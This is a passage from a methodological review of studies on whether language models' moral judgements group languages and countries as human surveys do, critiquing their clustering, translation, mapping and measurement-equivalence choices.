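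The milder verdicts in Chinese do not seem to reflect Chinese culture. On the Chinese stories, the models already condemned the narrator only 30% of the time, against 50% in the human answers, so greater leniency in Chinese moved them further from the human figure. But that figure is an imperfect measure of Chinese opinion, because Li and colleagues derived it by converting the "right choices" of a multiple-choice test into verdicts.

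### Values, political writing, advice and stories

Four other studies from 2026 measure things close to moral judgement. The largest, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July), covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with three Claude models. For each conversation, a model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, Claude's replies expressed. Anthropic then reduced the values to four axes, much as principal component analysis reduces survey answers to a map.

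Claude's replies differed most between languages on the axis from warmth to rigour. Replies in Hindi and Arabic were the warmest, with more polite language, humour and affirmation. Replies in English and Russian were the most rigorous, with more corrections and requests for evidence. On another axis, from deference to caution, Arabic was at the deferential end and English at the cautious end. Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, but people who write to Claude in Hindi may still differ from those who write in Russian in ways these controls miss.

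The four axes capture only 15% of the variation between conversations. According to The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, also assigned the value labels, and Anthropic could not fully rule out that it applied them differently in some languages. More importantly for clustering, a warm reply and a rigorous one can contain the same moral verdict. Anthropic did not sort the languages into groups, and two languages at the same end of one axis may be far apart on the others.

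*Clash of Languages*, from November, looks for groups in political writing. Eleven models wrote on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. A simple classifier, trained on the passages for and against, estimated where the neutral ones fell between the two sides. Each language's profile is the average position of its neutral passages on each of the 14 topics.

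Model answers were most similar between Spanish and Russian (a correlation of 0.67), German and Portuguese (0.57), Hindi and Swahili (0.50), and Greek and Chinese (0.39). These pairs cut across the civilisations that the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed in 1996, such as Western, Orthodox and Islamic. Across 330 combinations of clustering methods and civilisation maps, the ARI ranged from −0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.03. Huntington proposed nine civilisations and the test covered only 16 languages, so few pairs could match and the test would probably miss a weak relation.

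Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, had five small and medium-sized models answer 20 questions in six languages. The questions covered subjects such as health, business and education, and did not mention any culture. They then translated the answers into English and had another model guess which of six cultures each one reflected. Most guesses matched the language of the original answer. This is good evidence that a prompt in Hindi leads models to draw on Indian context, but an answer can mention Indian institutions or customs without expressing a different moral view.

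In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) studied the lessons that readers draw from stories. They took summaries of 14 novels from different countries, translated each into 14 languages and asked three people per version to state its moral, which gave 588 answers. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from people who read the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Sharing a language added only 0.011, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

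Nearly all the models gave more similar morals across languages than people did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of 14 languages. Wu and Piper interpret this as a loss of cultural diversity, but most of the human variation in their data is between individuals rather than languages. A model that gives one typical answer per language lacks that individual variation, so its answers would look more uniform even if it reproduced every cultural difference. A fairer test would sample several answers per language and check whether a shared language makes a model's answers more similar, as it does slightly for people.

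In the main experiment, Wu and Piper also told the models to answer as a native speaker from a particular country. When they used prompts in the local language instead, GPT-4o's answers became more alike across languages and Gemini's became less alike, but both models' answers were still more uniform than people's.

| Study | What the models produce | Moral judgement? | Languages grouped? |
|---|---|---|---|
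| Vida and colleagues | Choices about whom to spare | Yes | Yes, 10 |
| Jin and colleagues | Choices about whom to spare | Yes | Yes, 107 |
| Li and colleagues | Verdicts on personal conflicts | Yes | No, only 2 |
| Anthropic | Everyday replies, labelled for values | Partly | No |
| *Clash of Languages* | Political passages | No | Yes, 16 |
| Jain and Chopra | Practical advice | No | No |
| Wu and Piper | Morals of stories | Partly | No |

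### Rival explanations

A difference between a model's answers in two languages may have nothing to do with the moral views of their speakers. Each of the usual explanations predicts a different pattern of clusters:

| Explanation | Expected clusters |
|---|---|
| Culture in the training text | Languages group as their speakers do, and different models agree |
| Translation | Models that receive the same translation agree, but a new translation changes the groups |
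| Weaker skill in some languages | Languages with little training text fall together, with preferences close to indifference |
| Refusals | Languages with many missing answers fall together |
| Noise | Groups change with each rewording or repetition, and models disagree |

The two Hebrew entries and the disagreement between Llama and GPT-4 suggest that noise explains part of the MultiTP clusters. Noise cannot explain all differences between languages, however, so prompt language can have a real effect without producing stable groups. In *Clash of Languages*, the average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern across languages and topics with a mean correlation of 0.61, whereas noise would give a correlation of about zero. Jain and Chopra tested one model on factual questions about different countries and found that accuracy varied significantly between languages, but not between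 versions of the questions with different random strings attached.

The shared pattern in *Clash of Languages* could still come from translation, because all 11 models received the same translated phrases. The researchers estimated the effect of wording by swapping one word for a near-synonym, such as "regarding" for "about". This moved the neutral position by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. They argue that translation is unlikely to account for the whole language effect. But swapping one word had more than half the effect of changing the language, and a new translation would change several phrases at once. Settling the question would require a second, independent translation.

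When Li and colleagues translated their stories with Google Translate instead of language models, the language of the reasoning still had about twice the effect of the language of the story. Translation errors cannot explain the effect of reasoning language, since the story stays the same when only that language changes. The effect could also come from the length of the reasoning, which was about a quarter as long in Chinese, or from the instruction to think as a native speaker, which may have prompted the models to play a role. Telling the models to write in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it.

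Translation is harder to rule out in MultiTP. Human raters assessed 44 of the languages, and most scored at least 3 out of 5 for how much meaning the translation preserved. Amharic, Polish and Albanian scored below 2.5, but two of those scores come from a single rater. Wu and Piper found no significant difference in how much people agreed about a story's moral when they read it in translation. This suggests machine translation did not badly distort the human answers, but a model might be more sensitive to odd phrasing than a person.

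Refusals seem to matter least in the studies that examined them. When *Clash of Languages* dropped every combination of model, language and topic that included a refusal, the share of systematic variation related to language rose from 62% to 69.5%. They could matter more in MultiTP, where models tended to avoid questions about subjects such as gender, and Jin and colleagues do not report how refusal rates differed by language.

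Models may answer moral questions differently across languages because they are less skilled in some of them, or because they absorbed the views in each language's texts. The first explanation has more support. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' judgements in several languages with those of people. The models matched human judgements best in English on every data set but one, and they still did best in English when the researchers compared answers in each language with judgements from its own speakers. If models simply absorbed the views in each language's texts, they should match Hindi speakers in Hindi about as well as they match English speakers in English. The comparison is weaker evidence if speakers of some languages disagree more among themselves, because that would lower the best possible score in those languages.

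Jain and Chopra also found that advice was worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, so the judge was not just marking down Hindi text.

Differences in how well the model understands each language could also explain two of the four MultiTP clusters. A model that often misreads a dilemma answers partly at random, which pulls its choices towards 50%. It would then sometimes spare pets over humans, as Llama 3.1 70B does in cluster A, or spare fit and unfit people about equally often, as it does in cluster D. Both clusters contain many languages with relatively little text online, such as Hausa, Igbo, Lao and Sesotho. The explanation doesn't fit Dutch, which has plenty of text online but is in cluster A, or Samoan and Haitian Creole, which have little but are in clusters B and C.

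Jin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a language's number of speakers and how far a model's answers in that language were from human ones, so they reject the idea that models do worse in less widely used languages. But the number of speakers is a poor measure of how much training text a language has, and distance from human answers doesn't reliably measure skill, since partly random answers can also be close to human ones. Llama 3.1 70B was closer to human preferences in Luxembourgish (a distance of 0.37) than in English (0.58).

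The cultural explanation makes the strictest prediction, that model answers will match human data. Jain and Chopra's results make it plausible, because they show that the prompt language brings local context into a model's answers. The direct tests have not confirmed it. *Clash of Languages* compared its language profiles with World Values Survey answers on 11 topics, and no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The correlation between moral ratings and institutions in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* was not significant in the Mantel test either.

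These tests could easily have missed a real relation. With 16 languages, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant even in a single test, and with 11 it must be higher. Culture may therefore moderately influence which languages get similar answers from a model, but no study has yet separated its influence from the effects of translation and the model's skill in each language.

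## Whether models group named countries as surveys do

Researchers don't have to convert languages into countries when the prompt names a country. They can build a profile for each country from a model's answers, cluster the profiles, and compare the clusters with those from a survey of the same countries. The main study to do this used very small models. Most later work with stronger models measures other things, such as how close a model's answers come to each country's average.

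### The first cluster comparisons

A team at Utrecht University made the most direct comparison. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* combines the World Values Survey (WVS) with a 2013 Pew Research Center survey that asked people in 39 countries about eight acts, such as drinking alcohol or having an abortion. Respondents could call each act morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The team scored five small models by the log probabilities they gave to approving and disapproving statements about each country. The largest, GPT-2 Large, has 774 million parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

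The team clustered the survey and model profiles with k-means, using the number of clusters that gave the survey data the highest silhouette. They compared the results by adjusted Rand index (ARI) and adjusted mutual information (AMI). *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (2024), an earlier version of the study with the same scores, reports that the team tried every number of clusters from one to ten, although the silhouette is defined only for two or more clusters.

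| Source | ARI, WVS | AMI, WVS | ARI, Pew | AMI, Pew | Variance across countries, WVS | Variance across countries, Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | – | – | 0.075 | 0.138 |
| BLOOM | 0.015 | −0.011 | 0.008 | −0.004 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| OPT-125M | −0.073 | 0.037 | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.012 | −0.002 | 0.087 | 0.068 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
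| Qwen 0.5B | 0.291 | 0.138 | −0.019 | 0.065 | 0.021 | 0.019 |

Most of the agreement scores (ARIs) are close to zero, the average for random groupings. Qwen's ARI of 0.291 on the WVS stands out, but its score on the Pew data was slightly negative. The team repeated the analysis with only the topics on which countries disagree most, where any clusters should be easiest to find. All five models, including Qwen, then had WVS scores between −0.021 and −0.012. Across both surveys and all three selections of topics (all, most disputed and most agreed on), 14 of the 30 ARIs are negative and the median is 0.007.

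The standard deviation across countries is about 0.27 for people's WVS scores and 0.06 to 0.15 for the models' scores. This gap does not by itself show that the models compressed the differences between countries, because the two sets of scores are in different units. A survey score lies between −1 and 1, whereas a log probability difference can be any size. Doubling all of a model's scores would double their standard deviation without changing how the model ranks the countries.

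The team also checked whether the models' scores vary most between countries on the same topics as the survey responses do, a comparison that does not depend on units. In the WVS, countries differ most on sex before marriage and homosexuality (variances of 0.219 and 0.209) and least on theft and violence (0.015 each). The models did not reproduce this order. The correlations between human and model variances ranged from −0.200 to −0.035, and BLOOM's scores for homosexuality hardly differed between countries. On the Pew data, two models reached correlations of about 0.6, but with only eight topics, neither was statistically significant.

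Finally, the team tested whether the models could correctly label the judgements of people in two countries as "similar" or "dissimilar". For countries in the WVS, the models were right in 48.5% to 50.9% of cases, about the rate expected from random guessing. GPT-2 Large gave the same answer nearly every time.

### What larger models changed

Two follow-ups from Utrecht tested stronger models. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, correlated model scores with survey scores across all combinations of country and topic. On the WVS, the correlation was 0.543 for GPT-3.5, 0.504 for GPT-4o and 0.440 for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Size alone did not ensure a high correlation, since Llama 2 70B had a correlation of −0.329.

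*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason briefly, and then give a score from −1 to 1. It averaged five answers per question. Correlations with the WVS were much higher, ranging from 0.666 for o1-mini to 0.903 for Claude 3 Opus, with GPT-4o at 0.890.

Neither paper's main results include an ARI for countries. The dendrograms in *Exploring Cultural Variations* group the models themselves, according to how similarly they score countries and topics. The correlations are not a good substitute, because they mix differences between countries with differences between topics. A model that gave every country the world average for each topic could not form any clusters, but it would still get credit for rating divorce as more acceptable than theft. Its correlation with the survey would be

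r = √[B / (B + W)]

where B is the variance between the topic averages and W is the average variance between countries on a single topic. W is 0.075 in the first study's survey data. That study also reports the overall average and the averages for five topics, which together imply that B is at least 0.024. The correlation would therefore be at least about 0.50. GPT-4o's 0.504 in the earlier follow-up could come entirely from knowing which acts people everywhere condemn most.

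A correlation of 0.90 is much harder to explain this way. B would have to be more than four times W, and the published topic averages do not suggest a ratio that high. The best models in *EvalMORAAL* almost certainly captured some differences between countries. Subtracting each topic's world average from both sets of scores before correlating them would show how much they captured.

*EvalMORAAL* also reports that the average correlation was 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere, with the weakest results in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. The models may contain less information about these places, or may default to Western views when their predictions are uncertain. Part of the gap could also be statistical. Where people condemn nearly every act on the list, the scores for different acts are close together, so errors of a given size lower the correlation more. If a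 model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 in every country, its correlation would be 0.89 where topic scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, and 0.60 where they have a standard deviation of 0.15.

The two follow-ups also report very different correlations with the WVS for the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.036 in *Exploring Cultural Variations* and 0.661 in *EvalMORAAL*. Both figures come from log probabilities, both papers use the same two sentence templates, and three of their five pairs of phrases are identical. The difference remains unexplained, so the exact values should be treated with caution. The general finding that newer models track survey answers better than GPT-2 did is more secure, because it also appears when models give direct ratings.

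### Distances between countries inside models

A model might represent two countries as similar even if its answers do not show it. Arif and colleagues looked for such similarities in the internal activity of three models. They used 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as a guest handing a wrapped present to a host in Indonesia. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another language model, wrote the situations based on the country descriptions in the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs.

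Just before a model begins its answer, its internal state is a long list of numbers. For each country, Arif and colleagues averaged these lists over all the situations and subtracted the average for all 75 countries, leaving what was distinctive about that country. The distance between two countries is one minus the cosine of the angle between their resulting lists, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction.

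The human profiles come from 33 WVS items and the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The survey covers 43 of the countries, which form 903 pairs. The table shows the rank correlations between the model distances and the survey distances.

| Model | Correlation with survey distances | After removing geography | Highest correlation at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
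| Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

A model processes text in successive stages called layers. Arif and colleagues chose one layer per model in advance, using separate data, so they could not pick the most favourable result afterwards. The first two columns of correlations come from these layers.

Neighbouring countries tend to have similar values, and a model might place them close together merely because texts mention them together. Physical distance has a correlation of 0.25 with the survey distances. To remove this influence, the researchers converted all the distances to ranks. They then predicted both the model and the survey distances from physical distance and from whether the two countries lie in different world regions or subregions, and correlated the errors of the two predictions. A positive correlation means that countries with more similar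 survey answers tend to be closer inside the model even when location is held constant.

All three correlations remained after this control. A Mantel test with 2,000 shuffles gave a p-value of 0.0005 for each model, the lowest that many shuffles can produce.

The models' grouping of countries might also reflect the situations in the prompts, because each country has its own set, taken from a description of its customs. If the descriptions of two countries both emphasise respect for elders, their situations will resemble each other, and so will the model's internal states, regardless of what the model has learned about the countries. This could also help explain why the three models arrange the countries so similarly, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.86 between them. Giving every country the same situations would remove the problem, as would using only the change in the internal state when the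 prompt names the country, which Arif and colleagues do in another analysis.

The survey profiles cover trust, politics and family life as well as moral judgement. The results make it plausible that models contain some of the cultural similarities found in surveys, but given the correlations, models could still misplace many countries.

### Country prompts on frontier models

Whether a model uses its knowledge of a country depends on how the prompt mentions the country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* put 101 WVS questions to four models released in 2025 and 2026, for 13 countries. One prompt used only the country's language. The others said that the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

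The researchers measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each answer was from the distribution of human answers. The table shows how much closer the model's answers were to that distribution with each prompt than with the plain English question.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
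| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three country prompts had about the same effect. The improvements were small. When GPT-5.4 made a forecast, its answers moved by 0.261 on average but ended only 0.073 closer to the human answers, which were still 0.270 away.

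Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable because the model gives a single answer, while people within a population disagree. If 60% of people answer yes and 40% answer no, the best single answer is still 0.4 away from the human distribution. A fairer test of forecasting would be to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option.

The forecasts improved most for countries whose values differ greatly from the models' usual answers. Jordan had the largest gain for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. For GPT-5.4, the gains were only 0.010 for Britain, 0.018 for Canada and 0.025 for the United States. Such small gains could partly reflect that countries close to a model's usual answers have less room for improvement, but Qwen's forecasts for these three countries were worse than its plain English answers. The researchers conclude that models handle large contrasts between countries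 better than fine ones. If so, clusters based on these forecasts would probably separate Jordan from Britain, but might not show whether Britain is closer to Canada or to the United States.

How well a model matches surveys also depends on the topic. GPT-5.4's forecasts broadly recovered the order of the countries on religiosity, with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco well above the world average and China, Canada and Britain well below it. On trust in institutions, it overestimated India's level and missed China's unusually high one. A researcher could therefore find good agreement with human clusters using questions about God and poor agreement using questions about the courts or the police.

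### Personas built from values

*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* describes people by their values instead of their nationality. The researchers defined ten characteristics, including religiosity, national pride and trust in others, and generated all 93,312 combinations of their possible levels. gpt-oss-20B wrote a short biography for each combination. The researchers then had a model answer survey questions as each persona and placed the results on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

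The personas formed one elongated cloud. The researchers expected no clusters, and the design makes them unlikely because every combination of values appears exactly once. In real populations, some combinations are more common than others, and the common ones differ between countries. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can act on values described in the prompt, but not whether it can identify the values that people in Mexico or Japan tend to hold. When asked to choose a plausible country for each persona, gpt-oss-20B mostly chose countries in North America and Europe, especially the United States.

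The personas also answered the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Their scores for loyalty, authority and purity varied clearly with their values, while their scores for care and equality varied much less. If the same is true when prompts name countries, a model's clusters of countries would depend mainly on loyalty, authority and purity. But the persona prompts nearly supplied these answers. National pride was the best predictor of loyalty, and religiosity was the best predictor of purity. A model needs little cultural knowledge to give a high loyalty score to someone described as very proud of their nation.

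### Knowing a country's views and holding them by default

A model may correctly predict that most people in a country disapprove of divorce and still recommend divorce to a user there who has not mentioned where they live. Predictions that group countries as surveys do would therefore be evidence only of the model's knowledge of those countries, not of its defaults, which show in its answers to prompts that name no country.

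Arif and colleagues found that the defaults of the three language models they tested were closest to the United States. Adding "United States" to a prompt changed each model's internal state less than adding any of the other 74 countries did. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the documented customs of the five English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. Much of the gap therefore came from the models' defaults.

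Models can also describe a custom correctly but give advice that contradicts it. Arif and colleagues added false statements about customs to the prompts. Llama, for example, described declining a second helping as polite in Sweden, but after a prompt stated the opposite, it advised the user that declining was impolite there. Of the cases answered correctly with only the country named, Llama still gave the correct advice after a false statement in 26%, Gemma in 24% and Qwen in 52%.

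The models still had the correct information when given the false statement. In a smaller sample, the researchers prevented Llama and Gemma from using that statement while generating their answers. The models then gave correct advice in 89% and 86%, respectively, of the cases for which they had previously shown the right information. A user's mistaken remark about a country could therefore change a model's answers enough to put that country in a different cluster, even though the model has the right information.

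Jeripity Venkata studied the default advice three frontier models give on personal dilemmas for users in ten countries. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the World Values Survey benchmark. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and +0.68 for Germany. Only Japan had a negative gap (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models' advice reflects an outdated image of the Japanese as group-oriented.

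A model could produce similar results without stereotyping Japan if it gave every user the same advice. If that advice scored 3.75, roughly the average in the study, it would be 1.81 above the benchmark for Nigeria (1.94) and 0.32 below the benchmark for Japan (4.07), close to the actual gaps. For India, the gap would be +1.67, twice the actual figure, so the models do seem to have adapted their advice to Indian users.

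The benchmark may also be wrong. The audit labels survey question Q75 as gender roles, Q71 as authority, Q45 as divorce and Q31 as obedience. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, which uses the same survey wave, puts Q71 and Q75 under institutional trust, Q45 under traditional authority and Q31 under gender equality. Unless the audit only misprints the codes, it compares advice on women's careers with people's trust in an institution, and neither the average gap nor the result for Japan shows how far the advice is from local values.

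The audit's comparisons between prompts do not depend on the survey. Adding the user's country to an English prompt made the advice more collectivist in all three models, by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. Models can therefore default to individualist advice and still adapt it considerably once the user mentions a country.

### Whether the developer's country matters

The evidence so far is against the idea that models get their default views from the society that built them. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* compared Chinese and American models with survey respondents from both countries, and found that the Chinese models, like the American ones, answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

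The internal evidence is similar. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, but in Arif and colleagues' experiment its default was closest to the United States, as were those of the American models Llama and Gemma. Qwen's distances between countries also correlated more strongly with Llama's (0.86) than Gemma's did (0.70). Arif and colleagues suggest that the models arrange countries similarly because they learned from similar descriptions of them. Shared training text could also explain the American default, but the researchers did not test this.

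Models built for a particular language did not forecast local opinion better either. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested three of them on the countries they should know best:

| Local model | Country or countries | Forecast gain | Range for the four general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | Egypt, Jordan, Morocco | −0.022 | 0.036 to 0.121 |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite 8B | Russia | 0.010 | 0.023 to 0.081 |
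| Airavata | India | 0.031 | 0.032 to 0.108 |

This comparison is unfair to the local models, which are much smaller. YandexGPT gained slightly more than GPT-5.4 and Qwen when it answered as a Russian (0.020, against 0.012 and 0.006). To find out whether local training helps, researchers would need to compare models of similar size and general ability.

### How stereotypes sharpen clusters and compression blurs them

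A model can distort the differences between countries in two opposite ways. Stereotyping exaggerates differences between familiar groups and ignores differences within them. Compression makes all countries look more alike. An invented example with average ratings of divorce, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), shows how each distortion affects clusters.

| Country | People | Stereotyping model | Compressing model |
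|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.55 |
| Q | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.35 |
| R | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.65 |
| S | 6.0 | 6.2 | 4.45 |
| Best two clusters | {P, Q}, {R, S} | {P, Q}, {R, S} | {P, R}, {Q, S} |
| Average silhouette | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| ARI with the human clusters | – | 1 | −0.5 |

The human ratings are evenly spaced, so the countries form a continuum. The stereotyping model treats P and Q as traditional and R and S as liberal, and gives each country a rating close to its group's typical rating. Its clusters match the human ones perfectly and are much more distinct. A researcher who looked only at the ARI would conclude that the model reproduces the human pattern, although it has turned a gradual difference into a sharp division.

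The compressing model shrinks every difference to a tenth of its real size. Shrinking alone would leave the clusters unchanged, because the relative distances would stay the same. But the gap between neighbouring countries, before any errors, is now only 0.1. Errors of up to 0.2, which a change of wording could easily cause, are enough to rearrange the clusters. Standardising the scores before clustering would not help, because it would magnify the errors as much as the real differences.

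According to *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, GPT-5.4's forecasts exaggerated how far Argentina and Canada are above the world average in support for gender equality, and understated how far Britain is. On institutional trust, the forecasts for several low-trust countries were too close to the middle. The model also placed Argentina and Colombia slightly above the world average in optimism about science and technology, when both are below it. Because the two errors are similar, a cluster analysis would still group these countries together, as in the human data on that topic, even though both forecasts are wrong.

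## When human and model clusterings can be compared

A human and a model clustering may disagree simply because researchers grouped different things, asked different questions or cut the two trees at different heights. An agreement score is evidence about moral judgement only if the study meets several conditions, and none of the studies described so far meets all of them.

### The same units

The Moral Machine's clusters consist of countries, but Vida and colleagues clustered languages. They assigned each language to the human cluster with the most places where it is an official language. The table gives the number of those places.

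| Language | Western places | Eastern places | Southern places | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 | 4 | 5 | Western |
| French | 7 | 1 | 6 | Western |
| German | 5 | 0 | 0 | Western |
| Russian | 5 | 1 | 0 | Western |
| Portuguese | 3 | 1 | 0 | Western |
| Arabic | 5 | 8 | 2 | Eastern |
| Chinese | 1 | 4 | 0 | Eastern |
| Japanese | 0 | 1 | 0 | Eastern |
| Korean | 0 | 1 | 0 | Eastern |
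| Spanish | 3 | 0 | 17 | Southern |

Spanish is the only language assigned to the Southern cluster. Assigning Portuguese to the Western cluster is sound because the Moral Machine puts Brazil, where most Portuguese speakers live, in that cluster, along with Portugal and Angola. The only exception is Macau, which is in the Eastern cluster.

French is the doubtful case. It is classed as Western by seven places to six, and the vote would be tied without Jersey. Each place has one vote regardless of population, so Jersey (Western) and neighbouring Guernsey (Southern) each count as much as France.

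If the rule counted native speakers instead of places, French would move to the Southern cluster, because far more native French speakers live in France than in Belgium, Canada and Switzerland combined. Judging by population, the other nine languages would stay in their current clusters.

A simple way to test a mapping is to repeat the comparison with another defensible mapping. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the human clusters and those Jin and colleagues published for Llama 3.1 70B is 0.06, and moving French to the Southern cluster lowers it to 0.00. Both values indicate chance-level agreement, so the choice between these mappings doesn't change the conclusion.

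Vida and colleagues call a direct comparison impossible, yet they conclude that no model replicates the human clusters. These statements are compatible only if the conclusion means just that no model's tree contains the three groups of languages their rule produced. They also conclude more broadly that the models' preferences do not reflect those of the people who speak each language. This broader conclusion depends much more on the mapping, because the analysis includes no human profile for "French speakers" or "Spanish speakers".

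Jin and colleagues instead average the distances from human answers across each country's languages, weighting each language by its number of speakers. They present this as part of the method in their main text, but in their appendix they describe it as a suggestion for future researchers that their main analysis does not use. Their list of each country's languages also has gaps. For Ethiopia, for instance, it includes only Oromo, which is not among the 107 languages tested, and omits Amharic, which is.

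Averaging distances can give a different result from averaging profiles. Suppose half of a country's people speak one language and half speak another, and the country's human score for sparing the young is 0.5. If the model scores 0.3 in one language and 0.7 in the other, its average distance from the human score is 0.2, but its average score is 0.5, which matches the human score. Clustering requires a profile for each country, so the researcher would have to average the model's scores rather than the distances.

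A further problem is that countries with the same language receive the same profile. In Jin and colleagues' list, Spanish is the only language for 18 countries, so a model would always put all 18 together. Fifteen of them are in the Southern human cluster, so the model would appear to have captured what those 15 share, regardless of its answers in Spanish.

The usual correction for chance doesn't remove this advantage. Suppose twelve countries speak four languages, three countries per language, and the human data form two clusters of two languages each. A model that pairs the languages at random will match the human clusters a third of the time, scoring an ARI of 1, and will score −0.1 otherwise. Its average ARI is 0.27, although the ARI is supposed to average zero for random groupings. A fair test would shuffle whole languages instead of individual countries.

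Naming a country in the prompt avoids the conversion. The Utrecht team that compared model and survey clusters did this, and Vida and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, such as telling the model that it is a self-driving car in Portugal. If the study is about prompt language, researchers can restrict it to languages spoken mainly in one country, such as Japanese, Korean and Polish. Alternatively, they can average the human profiles of all countries where a language is spoken, weighted by number of speakers, and run a new clustering on these averages. The second approach allows more languages but merges countries such as Spain and Mexico before clustering.

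### The same items, scaling and algorithm

Two clusterings of the same countries can differ simply because they use different questions. Jin and colleagues test six of the nine Moral Machine preferences, leaving out those about the law, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course. A stronger preference for staying on course helps distinguish the Western human cluster, so leaving it out might change the human clusters too. A fair comparison would require clustering the human data again using only the six shared preferences.

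Items with the same name can also differ. The human score for social status compares executives with homeless people, whereas Jin and colleagues' version also includes doctors, criminals and adults of no stated status. Their dilemmas about saving more lives include some that compare pregnant women with other women. They also record percentages where the Moral Machine uses average marginal component effects (AMCEs), but this difference doesn't change the clusters, because converting percentages to AMCEs doubles every distance.

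Vida and colleagues come closer to meeting this condition. They used the original researchers' code to generate the dilemmas and compute the AMCEs, although the models read text instead of the pictures people saw.

Because standardised scores depend on the sample, researchers should also standardise both sides over the same set of countries or languages.

Khan and colleagues note that much of the research relies on the untested assumption that a model that resembles a culture on some issues will resemble it on others. They warn that narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture of a model. Agreement on dilemmas about cars should therefore not count as agreement on divorce or tax fraud.

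### The same number of clusters

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* imposes the survey's number of clusters on the models, which is better than letting the numbers differ for no reason. Jin and colleagues' four model clusters, for example, could never exactly match three human ones. If the human data form three clusters of four countries each, a model that reproduces them but splits one in half has an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.84, where 1 is an exact match.

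However, imposing the human number of clusters prevents the analyst from finding out whether the model's profiles form as many groups as people's do, or any groups at all. It can also make the score depend on noise. Suppose the human clusters are {A, B}, {C, D} and {E, F}. The model separates A and B from the rest, but its profiles for C, D, E and F differ only by noise. With its natural number of two clusters, its ARI is 0.44, which correctly reflects a partial match with the human clusters. If the analyst imposes three clusters, the division of the other four countries depends on noise. Dividing them into {C, D} and {E, F} gives an ARI of 1, while either of the other two ways of pairing them gives 0.17.

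Researchers can report two comparisons, one that uses the number of clusters chosen from the human data for both humans and the model, and one that chooses the number separately for each, because the two give different information. For the first comparison, they should also report how well separated the model's clusters are.

### Measurement equivalence in surveys

Identical questions may not measure the same thing everywhere. If a translator chooses a milder word for "justifiable" in one language, people answering in that language may give higher ratings without being more permissive. A question has measurement equivalence, or measurement invariance, when it works the same way in every group.

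Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on testing AI systems with human questionnaires, describe the usual model. A respondent's answer X to question i depends on an unobserved trait ξ, such as permissiveness:

X_i = α_i + λ_i × ξ + ε_i

The intercept α_i is the expected answer when the trait is zero, the loading λ_i is how much the expected answer changes per unit of the trait, and ε_i is noise. In its strictest form, equivalence means that people with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers in every group. Researchers usually test a series of weaker forms of equivalence by fitting the model to several groups at once and checking whether it fits noticeably worse when the groups must share parameter values.

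| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | Which questions go together | Whether a similar trait exists in each group |
| Same loadings (metric) | Also λ | How the trait relates to other things, such as age |
| Same intercepts (scalar) | Also α | The average level of the trait |

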